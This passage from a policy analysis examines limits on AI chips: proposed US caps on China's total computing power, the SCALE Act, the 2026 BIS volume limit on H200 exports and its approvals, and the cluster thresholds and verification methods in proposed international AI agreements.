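Even a working cap would have left China enough chips for a very large project. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the 14 per cent ratio implies about 14 million in the United States, and 10 per cent of that is 1.4 million. The Colossus 2 data centre has a little over 1.1 million. China could have matched it by putting most of its permitted chips in one place, but would then have had few left for serving users. The cap would also have risen every year with the American total.

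### What the SCALE Act would limit

Moolenaar put a stricter version of the plan into a bill in April 2026. One purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, is to prevent any adversary from approaching parity with the United States in its quantity of AI hardware. The bill would require the Commerce Department to presume denial for any licence that would cause adversaries' total AI hardware to exceed 5 per cent of the amount in the United States.

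This percentage is half the one in the letter, and it applies to more hardware. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other embargoed countries together, including chips abroad that their companies can use remotely. The limit applies separately to each performance measure, and the measures must include processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. China compares better with the United States on memory bandwidth than on processing power, so it might reach the memory limit first.

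Epoch AI's estimates already put China alone far above the 5 per cent limit. With 2 million H100-equivalents in China, the United States would need 40 million before the bill allowed any exports, and Chinese factories would keep adding to the country's total. The bill would therefore probably start as a near-complete ban. An exporter's lawyer might object that one more shipment can't "cause" China to exceed a limit it has already passed, but that reading would defeat the purpose of the cap.

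The cap also doesn't automatically cover weaker chips. The bill defines AI hardware as items in the control-list entries for advanced chips and related computers, plus anything the Commerce Secretary adds. A chip designed, like the H20, to stay below the thresholds in those entries wouldn't count unless the Secretary added it. Moolenaar's bill could therefore leave out the sub-threshold chips he warned about.

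### The 110 per cent limit

The bill also limits the performance of each chip. The Commerce Department would have to refuse to license any chip with more than 110 per cent of the performance of the best Chinese one. To count as the best, a chip has to be in sustained production at a volume that could meet at least 25 per cent of the adversaries' yearly demand for AI hardware. If no Chinese chip meets that test, the department would have to refuse all exports.

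Huawei's expected production in 2026 shows how sensitive this test is. Huawei is expected to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, more than any of its other chips, each with a TPP of roughly 8,000. Those 750,000 chips would equal a quarter of demand if Chinese and other adversary buyers wanted 3 million chips a year.

| Estimated yearly demand | Share the 950PR could meet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million chips | 30% | TPP limit of about 8,800 |
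| 3 million | 25% | TPP limit of about 8,800 |
| 3.5 million | 21% | No exports, unless another chip qualifies |

Demand is hard to estimate when buyers can't get all the chips they want, and a moderate error in the estimate could determine whether the result is a limit or a ban. The bill also doesn't specify whether to measure demand in chips or in computing power.

The faster Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, which would put the limit at 13,800. But Huawei is expected to make only about 430,000 of them in 2026, and many may contain dies from TSMC. The bill excludes chips from factories outside the adversary countries, so the department would need to know where Huawei got the dies. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,800, exceeds the limit in either case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has allowed case-by-case licences for it since January.

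The bill doesn't direct the department to approve any sale, even of a chip below both limits. To get a licence, exporters would have to certify, among other things, that they met a 50 per cent volume limit like the one on H200 sales.

The bill has made little progress. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker from the American Institute of Physics, listed no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction on 15 April. In August, PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026), another tracker, still listed it as in committee.

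Congress has moved faster on other chip controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require tracking of exported chips, and the third would restrict chipmaking equipment. The SCALE Act was not among them and, as Faisal describes them, none of the three would cap a country's total.

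### Who would supply the numbers

The Diffusion Rule required relatively simple data. Exporters had to attach a purchase order to each licence application and state the total TPP. BIS would publish how much of each country's quota was left. Approved data-centre companies had to report their chips twice a year. These records couldn't include smuggled chips, but BIS could calculate a country's used quota without estimates.

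Moolenaar's caps require estimates of things that no exporter can document.

| | Diffusion Rule | Letter of August 2025 | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total under the cap | Licensed chips, country by country | Chips in China, imported or domestic | Chips in adversary countries or accessible to their companies |
| Size of the cap | 790 million TPP | 10% of the US total | 5% of the US total |
| Limit on each chip | None within the quota | Slightly above China's best | 110% of China's best |
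| Main source of data | Purchase orders | Intelligence agencies | Commerce Department and Director of National Intelligence |

Under the SCALE Act, the department and the Director of National Intelligence would have to estimate how much AI hardware is in each adversary country, quarter by quarter, and how much came from domestic designers. They would also need a figure for the United States. The bill doesn't oblige American companies to report how many chips they own, so officials would have to estimate both numbers in the ratio.

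Uncertainty about smuggling alone could make the result unusable. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled computing power differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is 9 per cent of an American total of 14 million and nearly twice the SCALE Act's allowance.

Remote access also makes a country's total harder to define. If a Chinese company can legally rent some of a cloud provider's 100,000 chips, officials could count only the chips it rents or all those it might rent. The November 2026 rule on remote access narrows the problem by restricting what Chinese companies can use. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), although his letter had suggested letting Chinese customers rent chips up to the same limit as for chips they could buy.

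### Should the limit on each chip move?

The argument for a moving limit is that a fixed one goes out of date, as the MTOPS limits of the 1990s repeatedly did. Tying the limit to the best American chip would make it rise automatically, but Moolenaar objected that China would then benefit from every American advance. A limit set at half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B300, for example, would allow a TPP of about 19,800, more than twice as much as a limit based on the Ascend 950PR.

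A limit based on Chinese chips would let American companies compete with Huawei without giving China a chip much better than its own. Moolenaar also presented it as more objective in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026). Manufacturers could probably adapt to a limit that changed every year, since Nvidia had samples of the H20 within a month of the 2023 rule.

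The argument is weak because China is short of chips in general more than it is short of chips of a given speed. American chips that only matched the Ascend 950 wouldn't depend on SMIC's yields or on China's scarce high-bandwidth memory. A million chips with a TPP of 8,800 would provide about 560,000 H100-equivalents, half of what China's domestic producers may add in 2026. A moving limit without a cap on the total would allow the substitution that Moolenaar wanted to stop. With the SCALE Act's cap, the moving limit would have little effect while China remained above 5 per cent.

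Chinese decisions would also affect the American limit. If Beijing wanted to keep foreign chips out, Huawei could split its production among several models so that none met the 25 per cent test, though Beijing can already tell companies not to buy foreign ones. If Huawei mass-produced a faster chip, the limit would rise, even if the chip was inefficient and expensive.

Under the SCALE Act, the limit would be harder to lower than to raise. The department could lower it only after telling Congress in writing that a specific threat to national security required it. If the 910C had set the limit, American companies could have kept selling chips with a TPP of up to 13,800 after Huawei moved to the slower 950, as long as China's total stayed below the cap.

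## The 50 per cent volume limit on H200 sales to China

The Diffusion Rule's quotas and Moolenaar's caps never limited a sale. In January 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a quantity limit into effect when it relaxed its controls. The new policy followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, according to the BIS press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the rule, an exporter can qualify to sell China up to half as much of a chip as American customers have received.

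The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, so the rule reduces the need to replace strong chips with weak ones. But it also limits how many strong chips China can buy.

### The limits on each chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table compares three chips using their makers' ratings.

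| | Limit | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,800 | 20,900 | At least 39,600 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Below 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

AMD's chip is within half a per cent of the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose the figure to include it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, exceed both limits.

McGuire writes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the new TPP limit is 13 times what BIS permitted before. The baseline for that figure is a TPP of 1,600, below which a data-centre chip was unrestricted at any performance density. The H20 is a more realistic baseline, and the new limit is about nine times its TPP.

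The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Nvidia therefore can't use it for another chip designed only for China, like the H20. Such a chip would have no American sales, so its volume limit would be zero anyway. The relaxed review also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for chips shipped from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

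### Certifications and laboratory tests

An exporter must meet nine requirements to get case-by-case review. Two concern American supply. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It must also report the product's speed, memory, links and power consumption, and how many units it has shipped to American customers.

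Most of the other requirements concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security and explain how the buyer will screen its own customers. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A buyer that rents out its chips needs permission to pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users.

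Before shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than described in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and exporters that used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

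The tests also bring the chips into the United States from Taiwan, where Nvidia has them made. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggests that taxing the chips as imports might get around the constitutional ban on export taxes. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doubts that the arrangement would survive a court challenge and estimates that it would raise at most $6.75 billion. That maximum implies a price of about $30,000 for each of the 900,000 H200-equivalents that IAPS thought the rule allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell.

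### Half of American sales

The volume limit compares two totals for the same product:

TPP sent to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The American total runs from the product's launch to the date of the licence application. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so measuring by TPP gives the same result as counting chips. The rule identifies a product by its memory and links as well as its speed, so the H100 and the H200 count as separate products even though they have the same TPP.

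CNAS estimated the H200 limit from public data. Epoch AI put Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s at 4.3 million by the end of 2025, and CNAS inferred that about two million were H200s, since they reached the market later. To estimate the American share, it used Epoch AI's figures for where the world's AI computing power was in early 2025. The United States had 74.4 per cent and all other countries except China had 11.5 per cent, so CNAS assigned about 85 per cent of H200 sales to American users:

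2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

Both inputs are rough. If the American share were 75 per cent, the limit would be 750,000. McGuire treats all two million as American sales and gets about a million. BIS doesn't need these estimates, because exporters must supply their own figures. But even Nvidia may not know where a cloud company with data centres in several countries installs its chips.

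CNAS expected the limit to stay roughly the same because American buyers had switched to Blackwell chips. IAPS expected it to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter and then level off.

### A separate allowance for every product

The rule sets a separate allowance for each eligible chip and no combined limit, so the total China could buy depends on how many products BIS is willing to license. The table gives the allowances in H200-equivalents, which are the same as H100-equivalents.

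| Chips that BIS licenses | Allowance for China |
|---|---|
| H200 only | 850,000 |
| H200 and MI325X | 890,000 |
| All chips below the rule's limits | 2.3 million |
| Nvidia GB300, if BIS raised the limits | About 6.3 million |

The first three figures come from CNAS. It expected BIS to license only the H200 and the MI325X, because the government collects its 25 per cent on those chips. The H100 accounts for most of the difference between 890,000 and 2.3 million. If 2.3 million of the 4.3 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate were H100s, the same calculation gives China another 980,000.

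The GB300 figure comes from McGuire, who warned about applying the formula to newer chips. He calculated that half of American sales would be 2.5 million GB300s, enough for China to install more than ten times as much computing power in 2027 as it would with only its own chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would provide about seven times as much computing power as the allowance for the H200 and MI325X. BIS could extend the formula to newer chips by amending its own rule.

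A single 50 per cent limit on all eligible products combined wouldn't reduce the maximum that can be sold to China, because half of each product's sales adds up to half of total sales. Counting products separately is stricter in one respect, because Nvidia can't use its American sales of H100s to send China more H200s. The total allowed can grow because it has no fixed ceiling and each newly eligible product adds to it. A limit based on China's share of all computing power, like the one Moolenaar proposed, would not rise just because BIS made another chip eligible.

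The effect also depends on how old the eligible chips are. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the allowance for the H200 and the MI325X was about 6 per cent of the American total. CNAS acknowledges that if American computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will grow. After one such year, the same allowance would be about 2 per cent of the total. But if BIS kept making newer chips eligible, China could eventually get half as much computing power from American chips as American users had bought.

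### The case for the sales

In the rule, BIS gives few reasons for selling the chips. It writes that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The 50 per cent limit fits that aim, though it would let China come much closer to parity than it is now. In November 2026, the Commerce Department defended the policy by citing its "significant additional national security-related requirements", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

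Nvidia's case for selling the H200, like its case for the H20, was mainly about the market. Jensen Huang had lobbied for months for permission. According to J News Network, the company also stressed that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

### Criticism of the rule

CNAS, McGuire and IAPS all thought the volume limit was too high. CNAS calculated that the allowance was about twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026 and nearly equal to OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. The first comparison relied on a low production forecast. By Epoch AI's later estimate, the allowance equals about ten months of Chinese output, which is still a large addition for a country short of chips.

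They also doubted that BIS could enforce the certifications. According to CNAS, once the chips are in China, a buyer can easily pass them on or let a prohibited organisation use them over the internet. Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services, so CNAS considered it unrealistic to expect cloud companies such as Alibaba to report customers against the government's wishes. As a partial remedy, it suggested chips that can verify their own location.

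IAPS adds that BIS has little leverage once the chips are delivered. BIS can threaten to refuse further licences, but a company that has received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction may not need any more.

The promise not to affect American supply seemed just as doubtful. TSMC makes the H200 on the same process as Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times its capacity. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, and SK Hynix, the largest maker, had sold its entire output for 2026. CNAS therefore doubted that an exporter could credibly promise that making more H200s for China wouldn't affect American buyers. This objection is weaker for chips that Nvidia had already made and couldn't sell elsewhere.

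McGuire thought that BIS would have to refuse most or all exports if it applied the rule strictly, and that a loose reading would address none of the concerns behind the controls. He preferred a ban on all AI chip exports to China. BIS later came closer to the loose reading. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

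### 879,868 approvals

Nvidia disclosed the first approval on 25 February 2026. Meeks and Warren, two senior Democrats in Congress, said in *Meeks, Warren Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales* that the details of the licence had left them "more concerned than ever" about national security.

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. According to J News Network, the exact number was 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs in 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026.

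BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These four buyers account for less than a third of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but this doesn't automatically exclude them because the rule uses the export regulations' own definition of a military user.

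Nvidia had asked for much more, including 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone in one December 2025 application. The committee also warned that some firms named in Nvidia's applications might be fronts for smuggling.

### Few deliveries

The approvals are a poor measure of how many chips China received. The records the committee released list the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

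Beijing was a major reason. In January, CNAS cited reports that Chinese customs officials had told agents H200s could not enter the country, and that the government had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". By July, Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up its goal of self-sufficiency.

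The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Washington had allowed each company up to 100,000, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, another account of the same report. The committee's higher figure for Tencent includes its subsidiaries. Beijing wanted the remaining chips kept outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, and buyers needed approval from the state planning agency.

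The two governments' conditions left Chinese companies few places to put the chips. BIS would presumptively deny licences for their data centres abroad, while Beijing restricted deliveries into the mainland. Hong Kong was acceptable to both. According to IAPS, the American policy covers it, and Chinese regulators had told companies they could use the chips there. But Hong Kong lacked the data centres and electricity for large numbers of H200s. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, most of them reserved for Chinese customers.

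Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. This chip count is uncertain because Nvidia didn't publish a price or say how much of the total came from H200s, and complete servers would cost more per chip.

When Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November, she said the company's forecast included no further licensed sales to China. She didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report.

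Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had restricted remote access to American chips the previous day. Technopolis News reports that Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security policy and export controls that day. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first chair, as saying the company's board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Any of these events may have contributed, but none establishes why Nvidia stopped.

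### Whether the limit made a difference

The volume limit may have determined how many chips BIS approved. CNAS's figure for the allowance, 890,000 H200-equivalents, is about 880,000 actual chips, because an MI325X is about a third faster than an H200. BIS had approved almost exactly that number by May.

| Quantity | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 |
| Estimated limit for the H200 and MI325X, January 2026 | About 880,000 |
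| Approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $30,000 each | About 80,000 |

The match is closer than CNAS's rough inputs justify, so it may be partly a coincidence. If IAPS was right about continuing American sales, the limit would have risen to about 1.1 million by May, and BIS would have stopped well short of it. The allowance of up to 100,000 chips for individual companies also suggests that officials were restricting quantities in ways the rule doesn't mention. Only the sales figures Nvidia and AMD gave BIS could settle the question.

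The limit almost certainly didn't determine how many chips reached China. Even if all of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter were H200s, they would have amounted to less than a tenth of the estimated allowance, and earlier deliveries were small. Beijing's restrictions kept deliveries low, and Nvidia then stopped delivering the chips.

The limit could have mattered a great deal if the Chinese government had been more open to H200 imports. McGuire cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered two million H200s, more than twice CNAS's estimate of the limit. Requests for 3.4 million chips also suggest strong demand, although some may overlap if several suppliers applied to serve the same customer.

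If Beijing and Nvidia changed course, the limit would still depend on BIS's willingness to keep it. An application that exceeds 50 per cent only returns to the presumption of denial, and CNAS notes that the administration could still approve it or change the rule. The defence bill's planned ban on Blackwell-class sales would reportedly leave the H200 allowance in place.

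## Cluster thresholds in proposed international agreements

American caps on China's computing power would not limit American developers. Some researchers want limits on every country, because they think nobody should build much more capable AI until it is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published one detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which members would register and monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

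No government has adopted the plan, and the United States and China have so far agreed to much more modest measures. In September 2026, they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should make major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

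### The 16-chip threshold

The MIRI draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. A "covered chip cluster" exceeds at least one of two limits:

computing power: 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP

memory: 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit and are not covered. Three of these servers in one building count as a covered cluster, as does a single NVL72 or CloudMatrix 384. The November 2026 US rule on remote access also adds up chips' total processing performance (TPP), but its threshold is about 760 H100s.

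Members would have 120 days to find their covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, listing serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

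The draft limits how members use chips, but not the size of a declared cluster or a country's total. The treaty's governing council could, however, limit yearly chip production. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what Tencent's Hunyuan-Large took, and requires approval for runs above 10²². If inspectors can't verify what a cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off.

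### Why so low?

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly to match the training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could therefore train small models, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

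The threshold also exempts almost all private owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a hobbyist would need roughly 50 to 160 PCs to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues did not set a lower limit because small clusters are hard to find, though they think it might eventually have to fall to 8 H100s.

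At the same speed, 16 H100s would need 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level above which the Diffusion Rule restricted exports of model weights, so the threshold could be criticized as far too cautious. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and that the training needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If the threshold fell at the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to about 0.6 in three years and would cover ordinary PCs a year or two later. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, a restriction that Scher and colleagues admit is controversial.

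Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight plans for international agreements or for verifying them, three of which limit the speed of a cluster. The table converts these limits to numbers of H100s, using the H100's 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No ban on size |
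| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 100 H100s | 10¹⁹, or 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1,000 H100s | 10²⁰, or 100,000 H100s |

Huawei's Horinger data centre, at an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, would be illegal under *A Narrow Path* but could get a licence under Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Both plans would ban Colossus 2 at its present size. Aguirre also proposes that chips report their computation to an international agency, which could lower the limits as algorithms improve. A treaty that counts operations per second has to specify a number format, because each limit would allow only half as many H100s at their 8-bit speed as at their 16-bit speed.

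### How many H20s or Ascends make 16 H100s

By rated computing power, the threshold is equivalent to about 107 H20s or 20 Ascend 910Cs:

H20: 253,184 ÷ 2,368 = 106.9

Ascend 910C: 253,184 ÷ 12,480 = 20.3

(The calculation for the Ascend uses the lower of its published speeds. At the higher one, the result is 19.8.)

The table gives the largest number of each chip that would stay within the threshold on each measure. That number changes if the measure is memory. The draft limits memory capacity but not memory bandwidth.

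| Chip | Computing power | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Owners of H20s, who are mostly Chinese companies, have a strong reason to care which measure a treaty uses, while owners of GB200s have none. If the treaty counted only computing power, a company could keep 106 H20s outside the register, though together they have eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. American negotiators could object that this leaves a lot of text generation unmonitored.

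The limit on memory capacity would give China grounds to complain. Its companies would have to register 14 H20s, which have the computing power of only 2.1 H100s, or 11 Ascends, which have the computing power of 8.7 H100s, while an American company could own 16 H100s without registering them. China might propose a limit on memory bandwidth instead, which would allow a company to own 16 Ascends without registering them, rather than 10.

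Mixed clusters raise the same problem. Suppose a laboratory has one server with eight H20s and another with eight Ascend 910Cs:

computing power: (8 × 2,368 + 8 × 12,480) ÷ 15,824 = 7.5 H100s

memory: (8 × 96 + 8 × 128) ÷ 80 = 22.4 H100s

The laboratory would have to register the two servers because of their memory, although they have less than half of the permitted computing power.

China could also ask for its chips to count for less because they achieve less of their rated speed. The draft refers to "effective" computing capacity but adds up rated speeds. If an Ascend delivers 60 per cent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found, the computing limit would allow 26 of them instead of 20. But better software would soon make any such adjustment out of date.

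Scher and colleagues defend computing power as the main unit because they consider operations per second the most relevant measure of a chip, and memory less important. That choice is reasonable for a treaty about training. It matters less for a register than for a cap, since a company above a register's threshold has to accept monitoring but keeps its chips.

### From many small chips to many small clusters

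A cluster threshold doesn't limit the number of clusters below it, so many small clusters could replace a large one. A thousand clusters of 16 H100s have as much rated computing power as the cluster that trained Llama 3. They would be much less useful for training a single model, but about as good for running copies of a finished one. The draft allows people to keep running existing models, so the lack of a total limit is deliberate for that purpose.

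For training, the draft counts all chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledged that the original wording, which counted only computing power, did not address this well enough. MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026 and estimates that it would nearly double the cost of such a violation. The limit makes each unregistered cluster smaller but doesn't cap the number of clusters, so the treaty also depends on knowing where most of the world's chips are.

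### Checking a total

Members would need to track new chips, find existing ones and monitor how owners use them. For each of the main methods, the table gives the smallest cluster for which Scher and colleagues rate it very useful to foreign inspectors.

| Method | Smallest cluster, in H100s | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | 16 | Smuggled and resold chips |
| Compulsory registration | 16 | Owners who don't declare their chips |
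| Inspections | 100 | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | Sites that resemble ordinary buildings |
| Electricity use | 10,000 | AI sites that resemble other heavy users |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Projects whose staff stay silent |

New chips are the easiest to count, because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Under the draft, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's chip factories would have to admit inspectors too.

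Records are less complete for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those could include many clusters of 16 chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue against having inspectors look for data centres instead of chips, because more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI and some sites run classified government networks. With a register of chips, inspectors would not need to visit most data centres.

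Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar limit, since cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw large amounts of power around the clock.

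A fleet of weaker chips is easier to find because it needs more electricity and a larger site to provide the same computing power. Going by the systems' power figures, 10 megawatts can run about 12,500 H100-equivalents in NVL72s but only about 5,400 in CloudMatrix 384s. More efficient chips make a fleet harder to find, which is one reason the draft restricts research into them.

The treaty's threshold is more than 600 times smaller than the smallest sites satellites can reliably detect. To find sites too small for satellites, inspectors would depend on paperwork and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds get lower. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a government deliberately concealed it.

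Scher and colleagues give a timetable that covers clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest. The two years are hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. They argue that the delay matters little at first because most chips are in large clusters.

### Cost, privacy and sovereignty

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether members can verify compliance. But the checks needed to make an agreement credible are expensive and intrusive.

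Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and mean losing some benefits of AI. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify this. To reduce the cost, the treaty would leave most large data centres where they are and add monitoring equipment, and governments could buy chips from smaller owners or offer them cheap electricity at monitored sites. Inspections would still cost money, and the cost rises as the threshold falls because more owners come under the rules.

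Monitoring could also expose trade secrets and personal data, or help governments control their citizens. The draft bars inspectors from taking data away from a training site and allows less physical access at sensitive ones. On government control, the draft argues that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more than a register of chips would. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

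An article from Fudan University in Shanghai criticizes the US review, under its export rules, of projects that buy more than 1,000 chips. It calls the review largely "one-way transparency" because buyers would have to reveal commercially sensitive information. The treaty would make disclosure mutual between the United States and China, at a far lower threshold. Other members would have less say because the governing council would initially consist of those two countries, though it could admit others. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who leads in AI.

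The United States and China, the two leading members, could also each veto inspections on their own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for the missing inspections, and it gives both countries all the data the technical body collects.

NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, rejects the whole approach. It calls applying the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI, a general-purpose technology, a category error, and argues that China would gain from slowing its competitors while it catches up. The first objection is weaker against a register of chips than against a limit on AI models, because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. But the same chip can train a prohibited model or analyse medical scans,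 so inspectors have to find out what each cluster is doing as well as count the chips, whereas counting might be enough for missiles.
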